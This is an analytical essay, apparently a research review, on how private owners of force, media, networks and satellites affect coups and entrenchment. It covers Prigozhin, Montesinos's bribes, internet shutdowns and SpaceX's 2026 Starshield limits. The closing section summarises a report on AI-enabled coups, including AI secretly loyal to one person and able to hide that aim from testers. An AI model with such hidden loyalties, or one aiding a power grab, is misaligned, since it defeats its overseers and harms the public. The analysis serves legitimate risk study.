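On June 23, 2023, after months of conflict with the Defense Ministry, Prigozhin sent his men from Ukraine into Russia. They captured the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and some got as far as Kolomna, about 120 kilometers from Moscow, according to *Prigozhin's Mutiny by the Hour* (Pir-Budagyan, 2023). The next day Prigozhin made a deal with the Kremlin and turned them around. War on the Rocks' *In Brief* reported that weekend that he would go to Belarus, the state would drop the charges against him, and fighters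 who had stayed out of the revolt could sign contracts with the Defense Ministry.

Most specialists call Prigozhin's revolt a mutiny. Maggie Dwyer, who interviewed more than 100 former mutineers for her book *Soldiers in Revolt*, noted on Russia Matters that coup leaders usually rely on secrecy, whereas mutineers act in public and want their demands known. According to an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Prigozhin wanted to renegotiate his terms with Putin and the defense ministry and did not intend to topple the regime. Putin used the word *myatezh*, which Berdy (2023), in *Take Your Pick*, translates as a kind of mutiny, insurrection or uprising. Igor Girkin, a former Russian intelligence officer, called it a coup.

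Under Powell and Thyne's definition, the march would count as a coup attempt only if Prigozhin was trying to remove Putin, but his public demands concerned the defense minister and the chief of the general staff. A coder would also have to decide whether a contractor paid by the state belongs to the state apparatus. The Cline Center's category of dissident coups could include an outsider like Prigozhin, but only if he was seeking power.

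The deal did not protect Prigozhin for long. He died on August 23, 2023, when his private jet crashed northwest of Moscow. Western officials suspected an assassination, and the Kremlin denied any part in it. The Defense Ministry had already collected Wagner's heavy weapons, and its new Africa Corps gradually took over most of the group's African operations. The state absorbed Wagner's men and contracts fairly easily once Prigozhin was gone.

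### What private plotters lacked

United Fruit and ITT never needed soldiers of their own. A company that could get the CIA to act had little reason to take the far greater risk of acting alone. Company-led coups may be rare only because companies had this safer option, so their rarity does not prove that they would have failed. A modern infrastructure owner with a friendly government could also try to get that government to act.

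Technology could change the conditions that made the Equatorial Guinea plot fail. Mann needed scores of men, a plane and a weapons supplier in another country, and any of these could expose him. A plot that needed fewer people and purchases would be easier to hide. Because Mann's men never arrived, the plot's failure doesn't show whether a small private force could have held the capital.

Prigozhin had thousands of armed men and had captured a headquarters, but no senior commander or minister openly joined him. More weapons might have got him to the Kremlin, but he would still have needed ministries, banks and the rest of the army to obey him, and few of them had any reason to think he had a right to give orders. This suggests that his lack of legitimacy was a greater obstacle than his lack of weapons, though the evidence is weak if he never wanted to govern.

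Legitimacy would matter less if machines could do the work of soldiers and officials, because fewer people could hinder a coup by refusing to cooperate. The need for foreign recognition has not been a major obstacle in practice. Obiang took power in Equatorial Guinea in a 1979 coup, and American oil companies later did business with him.

Private force has occasionally been enough to overthrow the government of a very weak state. In 1978 the French mercenary Bob Denard landed in the Comoros, a small island country, with about 50 men and overthrew the president. But he restored Ahmed Abdallah, a former president with his own claim to rule, much as Simon Mann planned to install the exiled opposition leader Severo Moto in Equatorial Guinea in 2004. Pedro Carmona, who took power in Venezuela in 2002, had the support of generals but no such claim, and he lasted less than two days.

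## Studies of entrenchment: does control of media, networks and AI keep rulers in office?

A sitting president already has the accepted right to rule that Prigozhin and Carmona lacked, and has to avoid losing it to voters, judges, legislators or protesters. Economists and political scientists have tried to measure how much it helps a president to control television, internet providers and surveillance software. They have more evidence than researchers who study coups, because elections, bribes and police contracts are more common than coups and often leave better records.

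### The price of television in Peru

Alberto Fujimori became president of Peru in 1990 and closed its Congress in a self-coup in 1992. Elections resumed in 1995. His intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, left the courts, Congress and private media in place but bribed many of the people who ran them. He demanded receipts, had some recipients sign contracts and filmed the meetings. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to calculate that he paid the owner of a television channel about 100 times what he paid a judge or a politician.

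Their data cover 1998 to 2000, when Montesinos was working to get Fujimori a third term. McMillan and Zoido estimate his monthly costs as follows:

| Whom he bribed | How many he needed | Monthly cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opposition members of Congress | 10 of 69, for a majority | Under $300,000 |
| Judges | A majority on the Supreme Court, and friendly judges for sensitive cases below it | About $250,000 |
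| Television owners | Every widely watched channel | More than $3 million |

The figure for judges is partly a guess, because many of the receipts are missing. Channel 4, which had the largest audience, received $1.5 million a month. Channel 2 received $500,000 and in return let Montesinos review each day's news before it aired.

McMillan and Zoido infer that television was the strongest check on the government, and they give two main reasons for the price Montesinos paid for it. Any one channel could damage the government even if he had bought all the others, so each owner could demand more money. Television also made abuses common knowledge, which citizens need before they will protest together. Judges and opposition politicians depended on television to be heard.

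Only the second reason concerns the strength of the check. Suppose that control of Congress and of television were each worth $5 million a month to Montesinos. If one member of Congress asked for too much, he could approach another, so he would pay only what the ten cheapest members would accept, perhaps $15,000 each. The television owners had no such competition and could demand a large share of the $5 million. If they got $3 million, television would cost twenty times as much as Congress despite being worth the same. The bribes therefore show that Montesinos valued television at $3 million a month or more, but not that he valued Congress less.

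Fujimori's fall is better evidence for television's importance. In September 2000 opposition politicians obtained a tape of Montesinos paying a congressman $15,000 to change sides. Channel N, a small cable channel that Montesinos had not bribed, showed it repeatedly. Activists set up large screens in the streets for people who could not afford cable, and the bribed channels soon showed it too. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

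But exposure does not always bring a government down. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, survived the release of similarly damaging recordings the same year. Fujimori was already weak, because the economy had slowed and his blatantly rigged re-election that May had set off street protests.

Private ownership made Peruvian television expensive to control, but Montesinos still bought five private broadcasters and a cable service. He failed to buy only Channel N, which belonged to El Comercio, an old family newspaper with sound finances and a reputation to protect. The broadcasters he bought were deeply in debt. Having so many owners to buy also made it more likely that one would refuse.

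An owner who refused could still lose his channel. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, said he turned down $19 million. In 1997, after the channel broadcast investigations of the intelligence service, the government took away his Peruvian citizenship. Foreigners could not own television channels, and a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. Ownership gave him little protection once the government controlled the courts, although his treatment provoked demonstrations in Lima and a protest from the US House of Representatives.

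### Television and votes in Russia and Italy

The Peruvian records show what a ruler was willing to pay for favorable television, but not how many votes it won him. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) examines how television unfavorable to the government affected Russia's 1999 parliamentary election. It compares results in areas with and without access to NTV, the only national channel independent of the government, which about three quarters of the population could receive. The paper estimates that NTV cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the major opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

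This was a very large effect for a party that won about 23% of the vote. The estimate is credible only if NTV reception was more or less accidental after accounting for other differences between areas, as Enikolopov and colleagues argue it was. It also comes from one election, in which voters could still choose between serious rivals. NTV was independent of the government but not neutral, since its owner, Vladimir Gusinsky, favored the government's opponents.

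In 2001 the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over NTV. The 1999 estimate suggests why the government would want this, but it does not measure how many votes the takeover gained. When a channel known for criticizing the government becomes loyal to it, viewers may stop trusting the channel, and some will look for news elsewhere.

Silvio Berlusconi of Italy is a rarer case, in which the owner of a television network became the ruler. His company, Mediaset, built a national network out of local stations in the early 1980s, and by 1985 its signal reached about half the population. The network broadcast mostly soap operas, cartoons, sport and game shows, and had no news programs until 1991. Berlusconi founded his party, Forza Italia, three months before the March 1994 election and became prime minister.

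Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2017), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, tested whether places that received Silvio Berlusconi's Mediaset channels early were more likely to vote for him. Mountains blocked the signal in some towns but not in others nearby, so they compared municipalities within the same small district, using about 7,500 municipalities in total. His party, Forza Italia, won a vote share 0.85 percentage points higher in 1994 where the 1985 signal was stronger by one standard deviation (a typical difference between municipalities). An effect of roughly this size persisted through 2008. It disappeared in 2013, when the places with a stronger early signal gave more votes to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party.

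Because the early programs contained no news, propaganda cannot explain the whole effect. Durante and colleagues find the effect mainly among people who first received Mediaset before the age of 10 or after 55, for whom it was close to 10 points. Those exposed as children later did worse on literacy and numeracy tests and took less interest in politics, and voters with these traits favored Berlusconi. The older viewers became attached to the network and later watched its news, which supported him.

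By 1990 almost everyone could receive Mediaset, so the comparison measures the effect of only a few extra years of exposure. Durante and colleagues estimate that without entertainment television in the 1980s, Forza Italia would have won about 1.5 points less in 1994, assuming that each year of exposure added the same amount. They calculate that Berlusconi's coalition would have won 18 fewer district seats in 1994, 61 fewer in 1996 and 40 fewer in 2001. The coalition lost the 1996 election, but in 1994 and 2001 it won more than 360 of the 630 seats in the lower house, so it would still have had a majority there without those district seats.

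These figures leave out much of television's possible influence, including the 1994 campaign coverage that every town could watch. The study also has weaknesses. Towns with a stronger signal were still slightly richer and better educated after most of the adjustments, though controlling for this barely changes the result. There are also no data on who watched in the early 1980s. Angelucci and De Sio (2023), in *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*, agree that early access had a lasting effect but argue that it changed viewers' values more than their politics.

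Silvio Berlusconi's control of the television broadcaster Mediaset did not entrench him in office. His coalition narrowly lost the elections of 1996 and 2006, and he left office after the second defeat while he still controlled the company.

### Who owns the internet when a government shuts it down

A government that cannot win people over through the media can try to stop them from communicating. To shut down the internet, it usually needs the cooperation of the companies that connect customers to the network. *Blocking the Bottleneck* (Freyburg and Garbe 2018) tests whether shutdowns depend on who owns these companies, using 33 national elections in sub-Saharan Africa between 2014 and 2016. Ten of these elections had a shutdown, which the paper defines to include blocking social media or slowing connections.

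They coded whether the state owned a majority of at least one provider, whether the country was an autocracy and whether the election was violent, and then looked for combinations that always occurred with a shutdown. Their results can be rearranged into a simple count of elections with shutdowns:

| | State owns most of a provider | State owns most of no provider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autocracies | 6 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
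| Democracies | 0 of 14 | 1 of 8 |

Shutdowns were about as common in elections with a state-owned provider (6 of 20) as in those without one (4 of 13). They were far more common in autocracies (9 of 11) than in democracies (1 of 22). Freyburg and Garbe's case that ownership matters rests on the autocracies, where shutdowns accompanied all six elections with a state-owned provider and three of the five without one. This is weak evidence, because if ownership had no effect and the two autocratic elections without a shutdown fell at random among the eleven, both would be in the group without a state-owned provider 18% of the time.

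Private ownership could still prevent some shutdowns, because a private provider loses revenue when it cuts off its customers. A foreign provider may also have to answer to courts, shareholders and reporters at home, and Freyburg and Garbe expect companies based in established democracies to be the most reluctant to comply. When Uganda's government ordered providers to block social media in 2016, the major ones obeyed, but Vodafone Uganda, whose owners were mostly British and Dutch, kept its service working. This is only one company, and it is not clear why its service stayed up.

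Private ownership may also only change whom a ruler has to pressure, since the government issues licenses and can arrest employees regardless of who owns the company. All three providers in the Republic of Congo were private in 2016. Large Indian and South African companies owned two of them, and a Congolese businessman whose family reportedly had close ties to the president owned the third. The interior minister still obtained a blackout during the election. Telenor also complied in Myanmar, although it belonged to an industry group committed to freedom of expression. A satellite operator with no staff or masts in the country is harder to pressure, which is why Iranians have turned to Starlink during shutdowns.

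Counting owners can also overstate how many companies' cooperation a ruler needs. In Cameroon, for example, the state-owned provider runs crucial parts of the national fiber network that its competitors depend on. A government in that position may be able to cut off private companies' customers without asking those companies.

Scholars disagree about whether autocracies are more likely than democracies to own their internet providers. The University of Konstanz's *The atlas of internet surveillance* reports that the more influential providers are mostly state-owned in autocracies and mostly private in democracies. Freyburg and Garbe found no such relationship in their African sample. The two results may be compatible, because Freyburg and Garbe counted any provider with a state majority, regardless of the provider's size. The atlas also covers transit networks, which carry traffic between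 providers. Ordinary users don't see these networks, so a state can use them to censor or spy without attracting attention.

*The political power of internet business* (Freyburg, Garbe and Wavre, 2022) introduced TOSCO, a dataset of who owned internet providers in 49 African countries from 2000 to 2019. According to Freyburg and colleagues' earlier working paper, *Telecommunications Ownership and Control (TOSCO)*, the dataset records each shareholder's exact stake and home country, and separates states, families, corporations and financial institutions. Researchers can therefore follow a provider before and after a sale, which a single snapshot of elections does not allow.

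TOSCO covers only licensed companies with a physical presence in the country, so it would omit a satellite service run entirely from abroad. Legal ownership can also fail to reveal a businessman's friendship with the president. Garbe, Freyburg and Maerz (2025), in *The Elite Networks Project*, therefore study owners' political connections. They are combining TOSCO with data on virtual private networks, which people use to get around blocks, to identify the providers that restricted access between 2017 and 2021. This should be a much better test of whether connected owners comply more readily.

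A study of who orders internet shutdowns cannot show whether the shutdowns keep rulers in office. Mobile internet was off across Gambia on polling day in 2016, and President Yahya Jammeh lost. In Senegal, the state no longer held a majority stake in any provider by 2016, yet Polity's *Internet shutdowns are increasing dramatically in Africa* (2026) reports five politically motivated shutdowns there within three years. The ruling coalition's candidate lost the 2024 presidential election.

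Rulers tend to order shutdowns when they are already in trouble, so these defeats do not prove that shutdowns are useless. But shutdowns cost sub-Saharan Africa more than $1.6 billion in 2024, according to allAfrica's *Offline and Silenced*, and some of the people who lose money are likely to be the government's own supporters.

### Surveillance and the survival of autocracies

Surveillance lets a ruler act against particular people while everyone else stays online. The most detailed evidence comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues (2023) matched government contracts for facial recognition with reports of protests and other unrest across the country. They found that local unrest led the police to buy more of the technology, and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

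Police buy more facial recognition where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison of places that bought more and less of it could mislead. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather outdoors but which the police cannot control. Weather that usually brings people out led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition. This is good evidence that something about those places had changed, but it is less certain that the software was responsible, since a police force that buys facial recognition may also be adding cameras and officers. The record of unrest comes from news reports, which are incomplete in a country that censors them.

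The suppliers, many of them private companies, also benefited. After winning police contracts, they produced more new software for both commercial and government customers and became more likely to export. A company that grows this way has little reason to refuse further orders. Refusing might not matter much anyway if the police run the software on their own computers, because the company would no longer control what it had sold.

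Less unrest does not necessarily keep rulers in office longer. The Chinese Communist Party faced no serious attempt to remove it in these years, so *AI-tocracy* cannot show whether facial recognition would have defeated one. *The Digital Dictators* (Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, 2020) looked directly at whether dictatorships survived. Of 91 that had lasted more than a year, 37 collapsed between 2000 and 2017. The survivors had, on average, used significantly more digital repression, including censorship, shutdowns and online surveillance. Autocracies that used more of it also faced a lower risk of protest.

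This comparison looks at the most relevant outcome, whether regimes survive, but has the weakest design. Digital repression became cheaper and more common after 2000, so a dictatorship that fell in 2003 had little chance to use it. Regimes in rich, well-organized states are also both better at surveillance and more likely to survive. The measures are expert ratings, and an expert who sees a regime survive a wave of protest may conclude that its surveillance must be good.

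Kendall-Taylor and colleagues report that dictatorships that increased digital repression tended to torture and kill more of their opponents. This suggests that digital tools mostly help the security services find people, and a ruler still needs officers who will arrest them.

### Keeping power and taking it

The evidence is strongest for the separate steps by which control of information could help a ruler. An independent channel can reduce the government's share of the vote, and surveillance can reduce protest. The evidence is far less certain on how much longer this keeps a ruler in office. The benefits also depend on the regime. Nine percentage points of the vote can decide a fair election but matter little to a government that invents the results. Suppressing protest matters most where elections cannot remove the ruler.

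None of these studies isolates the effect of one dominant private owner. In Peru, a single television owner might have demanded as much money as all the separate owners together, but Montesinos would have had only one person to win over. The state got what it wanted from private businesses in Russia by taking over a channel, and in China by becoming a valued customer.

Apart from Berlusconi, the owners in these studies are people whom a ruler pays, pressures, replaces or buys from. This is because the researchers started with governments in office and asked what helped them stay there, so an owner who tried to take over a state and failed would not appear in their data.

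Berlusconi's rise also depended on politicians from the start. In 1984 prosecutors in Turin and Rome demanded that Mediaset's transmitters be disconnected, because Italy's constitutional court had ruled against such national private networks. Prime Minister Bettino Craxi, his longtime political sponsor, legalized the networks by emergency decree. Corruption scandals destroyed Craxi's governing coalition in the early 1990s, and Berlusconi feared that the left would win the next election and end Mediaset's dominance. According to Durante and colleagues, that fear led him to run for office.

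His television channels had only helped him win votes. Once he was prime minister, officials and police obeyed him because he had won an election, and an owner who seized power could not give them that reason to obey.

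## Observed use: how satellite operators have restricted service

Unlike Berlusconi's television channels, which could influence voters, a satellite operator can cut off an army's communications. SpaceX has refused, cut or slowed service several times during the war between Russia and Ukraine. These episodes are the best direct evidence of how a private operator behaves when a state depends on it, although they come from a foreign war rather than a coup.

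### What an operator can change

A Starlink terminal is a small dish that exchanges data with satellites passing overhead. The satellites send the traffic down to a ground station connected to the internet, sometimes after relaying it to one another by laser. SpaceX's software decides whether to serve each terminal, so the company can change one user's service without touching the equipment. It has four main ways to do this:

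| Setting | What the operator decides | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account activation | Which terminals work at all | Terminals used by Russian forces, February 2026 |
| Permitted area | Where terminals work | Waters off Crimea, 2022 |
| Speed | How fast a terminal can move before it loses its connection | Ukrainian drones, October 2026 |
| Priority | Whose traffic slows down first when the network is busy | Cheaper commercial plans |

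A speed limit is more selective than it sounds. It leaves a command post or hospital unaffected but disables a fast drone.

When an army buys a satellite service, the seller continues to run it, unlike a tank, which the army controls after delivery. Daniel Newman, the head of a technology research firm, made this point with the phrase "subscriptions come with a landlord" in Newsweek's *Tech bros already control us, now they want to control our wars* (2026).

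SpaceX also depends on governments to run Starlink. The satellites last about five years, so SpaceX has to keep launching new ones, and it needs US licenses to do so. The US regulator and each country where it legally sells service must also approve its use of radio frequencies. Governments can close ground stations on their territory, though laser links let satellites bypass a closed station. SpaceX must also obey American sanctions, export controls and court orders. The US government could therefore shut down the network, but doing so would also cut off its own forces.

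### Ukraine from 2022 to early 2026

Musk is reported to have either cut a working connection during the 2022 naval drone attack off Crimea or declined to activate one. The second account is more credible, because his biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched off coverage but later accepted Musk's correction that it had never been on.

A second episode that year may have been more serious. According to the Associated Press's *Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine* (2026), Musk ordered a blackout in regions including Kherson and Donetsk because he feared Russian escalation. Reuters reported in 2025 that he gave the order while Ukraine was retaking territory, which would mean Ukrainian units lost a working connection during an offensive. SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate.

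A congressional aide told the Associated Press that long-standing concern about Musk's control was one reason for creating Starshield. The Pentagon now pays for the Starshield service that Ukraine uses, while Poland pays tens of millions of dollars a year for Ukraine's ordinary Starlink. The events of 2026 tested whether a government contract had moved control away from the company.

In February 2026 SpaceX disabled Starlink access that Russian drones relied on, according to Ukrainian officials whom Lunić cites. The two armies were so close together that blocking service by area would have cut off Ukrainian troops too, so Ukraine supplied a list of its own terminals to keep running. SpaceX acted at the request of the Ukrainian government, which was defending its territory.

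### The speed limits of October 2026

*The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) explains that Ukrainian forces use ordinary Starlink mostly for communications and Starshield for fast drones. Some of these drones ram Russian attack drones in the air, and others hit depots and headquarters up to 125 miles from the front.

In mid-October the Starshield drones began losing their connection above 100 miles per hour (161 km/h), about half the speed some had been flying. CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine* describes drones stopping in midflight and falling out of the sky. Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons wrote that the limits lasted from October 13 to 24, in a letter posted by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026). Other accounts give October 14 as the start date.

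Russia's jet-powered attack drones fly well above 161 km/h. An interceptor at half its former speed takes twice as long to reach the same point, so its crew must spot the target when it is twice as far away. The interceptor also can't catch a jet drone that has already passed it.

Still, the measured effect was modest. The New Voice of Ukraine's *ISW finds Ukraine's jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* reports that the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, estimated that Ukraine's interception rate for jet drones fell from 77% to about 74%. About 26 of every 100 drones got through instead of 23, an increase of about 13%. The rate doesn't account for the use of scarcer weapons instead. ISW later warned that the restrictions would put more strain on fighter jets and shoulder-fired missiles.

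Andrii Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's Third Army Corps, said the changes had affected military operations only briefly and had hurt civilians more. Shaheen and Coons write that Russia launched nearly 4,000 aerial attacks during the restrictions, and they cite reports that American personnel in Kyiv struggled to reach shelters. Some of the harm may have had nothing to do with Starshield. Kyiv said it had stopped receiving American intelligence on incoming ballistic missiles for several days that month, though Washington denied this.

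Ukraine announced on October 24 that the service was working again. The restoration may have been incomplete, since two soldiers told Cook in mid-November that the limits were still in place.

### Who gave the order

The most detailed collection of public statements is by Mollman (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute*. Together with the senators' letter, it shows how little the people in charge agreed:

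| Date reported | Speaker | Statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 15 | Musk | The US military and ultimately the president decide any limits on Starshield |
| October 16 | President Trump | He did not order the limits and did not know who had |
| October 17 | Secretary of State Rubio | Nobody ordered the slowdown; it "sort of happened" |
| October 20 | Defense Secretary Hegseth | SpaceX could impose limits under its terms of service |
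| October 21 | Rubio | Decisions about Starlink access rested with SpaceX |
| October 24 | Musk | SpaceX had closed a "loophole" in ordinary Starlink that Ukraine used for strikes |

Trump also said he didn't think Musk was responsible, while Vice President JD Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk. Ukraine rejected the claim about a loophole. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, said existing restrictions prevented medium- and long-range strikes with ordinary Starlink. A breach of Starlink's terms would also not explain limits on Starshield.

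Anonymous sources gave two main versions. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026), a Reuters report, cites two American officials and a Western official who said the order came from within the White House but did not identify the person who decided. Pentagon leaders had received a message that the service needed to be slowed, according to the passage quoted in Political Wire's *Order to Limit Starshield Came From Inside White House* (2026).

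Five days later, CBS News (*Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*) and the Wall Street Journal cited sources who said the decision was Musk's. The Journal's sources said that the order had caused confusion inside the administration, and that SpaceX representatives then contacted the White House to agree on a statement that the two had coordinated. Meduza's *Did Trump know Musk was about to restrict Ukraine's military Starlink service?* (2026) summarizes that report and an earlier one in the Telegraph, in which four sources said that Musk had proposed the limits to Trump and one of them said that Trump agreed.

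Both versions could be true. Musk might have proposed the limits, obtained approval or at least no objection from someone in the White House, and applied them while an official informed the Pentagon. Reuters' sources would then have seen the message, and the Journal's sources would have known where the idea came from. Rubio's statement that nobody gave an order is much harder to accept, because a cutoff at exactly 100 miles per hour looks like a setting that somebody chose.

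The sources also had reasons to shift blame, since administration officials could protect Trump by naming Musk and SpaceX executives could protect Musk by naming the White House. CNN reported on November 20 that SpaceX executives and defense officials had privately told lawmakers that the original decision came from the White House. The defense officials had a less obvious motive for saying so. The best-supported conclusion is that Musk took part in the decision and probably initiated it. Whether Trump approved it beforehand remains uncertain.

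Both men had possible motives, though these do not prove who acted. Musk linked the limits to the risk that Russia would destroy Starlink satellites, and that month he had called for Ukraine's prime minister to leave office. Trump had been pressing Ukraine to stop bombing Russian oil refineries, because fuel prices were high before the midterm elections.

Part of the confusion comes from the name Starshield. Musk wrote that the US government owns and controls Starshield systems. But Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, describes Ukraine's Starshield in a letter to Musk as a service that the government buys under contract and that runs over SpaceX's commercial satellites (Himes, 2026). He distinguishes it from government-owned systems that SpaceX is developing. Musk's statement might be accurate for those systems but misleading for the service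 that slowed down.

Himes also argues that using the commercial network gives SpaceX no right to change the service on its own. Hegseth's remark about terms of service suggests the opposite. The dispute is hard to settle while the contract stays secret. Even if Himes is right about the law, SpaceX may still have been able to make the change in practice. According to YAC News' *Militaries' reliance on SpaceX leaves wartime communications in one company's hands* (2026), which draws mostly on other outlets' reporting, the Journal reported that Trump later telephoned Musk to ask him to lift the restrictions. If so, the president was asking Musk to change a system that the president himself supposedly controlled.

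### The limits Ukraine reported in November

According to Zelensky, Ukrainian units recorded the speed cap again on November 9, and daily tests in different sectors confirmed it for five days. Sources in Ukraine's defense ministry said it applied over the front line and Russian-occupied territory but not over Ukrainian-held land. Zelensky objected that drawing this boundary meant partly recognizing the occupied land as no longer Ukraine's.

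SpaceX denied introducing new restrictions or changing its satellite operations. Zelensky said the company had told Ukraine that the problem was technical, and SpaceX called his account false. A technical fault would be unlikely to start at 100 miles per hour and stop near the front line, but the measurements all come from Ukraine. SpaceX may also never have fully removed the October limits, which would fit both the soldiers' account and the company's denial of anything new.

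Where Ukraine could use the service was also a political question. *Kill the archer, not the arrows* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukraine repeatedly asked Trump to allow Starshield to be used against missile launchers inside Russia. Kyiv evidently believed that the president could grant this. It was less sure whom to ask about the speed limits. Zelensky told the BBC on November 26 that responsibility was "technically SpaceX", but that he did not know who was responsible politically.

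Zelensky blamed the cap for successful strikes on electrical substations, because interceptor crews could no longer reach the drones near the front. He put Ukraine's interception rate for the fastest drones at about 70%. Russia was also launching far more of them, and Ukraine's prime minister expected up to 6,500 jet drones in November, 12 times as many as in August.

Suppose that 23% of drones got through in August and 30% in November. The number getting through would rise from about 125 to 1,950, but it would have reached about 1,500 even at the August rate. On these figures, the lower interception rate accounts for only about a quarter of the increase, and the larger number of drones may have caused some of the drop in interception. But several hundred extra drones could still do great damage to a power grid at the start of winter.

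Zelensky told the BBC that the restrictions were still hampering Ukraine's air defense in late November (Goncharova, 2026, *Starshield restrictions still hampering Ukraine's drone defenses, Zelensky tells BBC*). He repeated the complaint to the American channel Newsmax in early December. Russian state media, which have an interest in showing Ukraine as weak, quoted the Newsmax interview (Mironov, 2026, *Зеленский заявил об ограничениях доступа Украины к системе Starshield*), but the statement matches what Zelensky had told the BBC.

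### Congress looks for an answer

On October 15, nine senators, four Republicans and five Democrats, asked the Pentagon's inspector general, Platte Moring, to find out whether any American official had directed, approved or known in advance about the changes. Moring declined. According to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026), his office first suggested that the senators take their questions to the Pentagon's policy office. That office replied that the disruptions were a contractual matter for the Air Force and the Space Force, and Moring repeated this in his letter to the senators.

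Moring's reasoning is weak. The Air Force and Space Force can explain what the contract allows, but the senators had asked what officials knew and did, which is the kind of question independent inspectors exist to answer. He also relied on the view of a Pentagon office whose officials might have been involved. His spokeswoman said he might reconsider if new information appeared.

Other lawmakers tried to get answers directly. In an October 23 letter to the White House, Rep. Liccardo and other House members from Silicon Valley argued that either a contractor had made life-and-death decisions alone or Trump had restricted an ally's communications, and they considered both alarming (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The 105-member Congressional Ukraine Caucus demanded explanations on November 12, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine caucus of 105 U.S. lawmakers presses Trump, SpaceX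 over Starshield disruptions*. A day later, Shaheen and Coons told SpaceX to preserve its records and answer their questions by November 30.

These letters carried little legal force, since the Democrats who wrote most of them did not control either chamber. Himes wrote on November 20 that his staff had asked SpaceX for a briefing several times and received no substantive reply. He warned that he might stop supporting funds for the government-owned systems that SpaceX was building. The threat would become more serious in January 2027, when he was due to become the committee's chairman. One option is "ring fencing", a provision in the annual intelligence bill that withholds money from a project until the contractor meets certain conditions.

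As of early December, no official inquiry had publicly established who gave the order. Congress could still find out, especially if the House issues subpoenas. But the threat to withhold money from SpaceX is less credible because doing so could disrupt systems that American forces need.

### Iran: a higher price and an open channel

The Pentagon had already faced this problem during the war with Iran. It paid SpaceX's reported price increase because, as Lunić notes, it could not realistically replace the company mid-campaign. Charging more in wartime is ordinary commercial behavior, and paying a higher price is very different from losing the service. Still, the episode shows that even SpaceX's most powerful customer had little bargaining power in the short run.

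In Iran, by contrast, Starlink helped people communicate despite their own government's internet shutdowns. During the 2022 protests, the US Treasury widened a sanctions exemption for communications services, Musk activated Starlink over the country, and smugglers brought in terminals. When the government imposed a near-total blackout during the much larger protests of January 2026, people with terminals could still send out videos of the security forces' violence.

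Iran had never licensed SpaceX's Starlink service. It complained to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. The agency's regulatory board found that unauthorized transmissions from inside Iran broke international rules, but the service continued. Unable to pressure SpaceX's staff, the government jammed signals, searched for dishes and prosecuted people who owned them.

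A privately controlled satellite network weakened the Iranian government's control over information, but not enough to bring the government down. There were at most tens of thousands of terminals in a country of about 90 million, and the security forces crushed the January protests. Service continued because both Musk and the US government wanted it to. If either had decided otherwise, Iranians would have had no more say than Ukrainian drone crews had.

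### What carries over to a coup

SpaceX could alter a military service without clear public authority, and American institutions could not quickly establish who was responsible. This delay would matter more in a coup than in a war, because a coup is often over in two or three days. The October limits lasted about 11 days, and the inspector general took 12 days to decline the case.

Uncertainty about who restricted service could be especially useful to a president attempting a self-coup, because judges cannot block a presidential order they do not know about. If a friendly operator slowed the opposition's communications and both he and the president denied giving the order, lawyers trying to block it would first have to prove who was responsible. They might get an emergency ruling against the company without proving that, but only if they could show that the slowdown was deliberate. Ukraine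 was able to demonstrate the speed cap within days but could not get SpaceX to agree that it existed.

None of these episodes was a domestic seizure of power. In the United States, a judge could order SpaceX's managers to restore service and punish them if they refused. A restriction would also probably disrupt a government less in its own capital, where it has other networks, unless it had moved its essential communications onto SpaceX's network. Even Ukraine's drone crews, who had few alternatives to satellite service, kept intercepting most jet drones.

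The evidence also comes from one company with an unusually powerful and outspoken owner. A different operator might have refused to change the service, or might have quietly obeyed the US government. Restrictions are easier to notice than refused requests to restrict service, so the known cases may overstate how readily SpaceX interferes.

Shaheen and Coons asked SpaceX to identify everyone who had authorized or carried out the changes. The answer would help show how many people had to cooperate. Changing a speed setting probably takes very few people, and the engineers who do it may not know the reason for the change.

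## AI systems: the argument that they replace human accomplices, and the evidence

Anyone who seizes a country needs soldiers, police, tax officials and clerks to run it, and any of them can refuse to help. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could do these people's jobs, allowing one person or a small group to take over even an established democracy with hardly any accomplices. This would require systems that outperform the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking, weapons design and public administration, and that can also operate robots. No such system existed when the report was published in April 2025, so it uses invented scenarios to show how a takeover might unfold.

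### Three ways to need fewer people

Davidson and colleagues name three risk factors, each of which makes a different group's cooperation unnecessary:

| Risk factor | Human check it removes | AI it assumes | Whom it helps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An AI workforce openly loyal to one leader | Soldiers, officials and engineers who refuse, delay or report an order | Good enough to replace most staff in an army, ministry or AI company | Mainly rulers, but also owners inside their own companies |
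| Hidden loyalty | Staff who would notice tampering, and officials who vet what the state buys | Able to hide its aim from skilled testers and build it into later systems | Mainly owners |
| Exclusive access to powerful capabilities | Rivals and experts who could see through the plotters' plans or match them | Far better than human experts at strategy, hacking or weapons design | Both |

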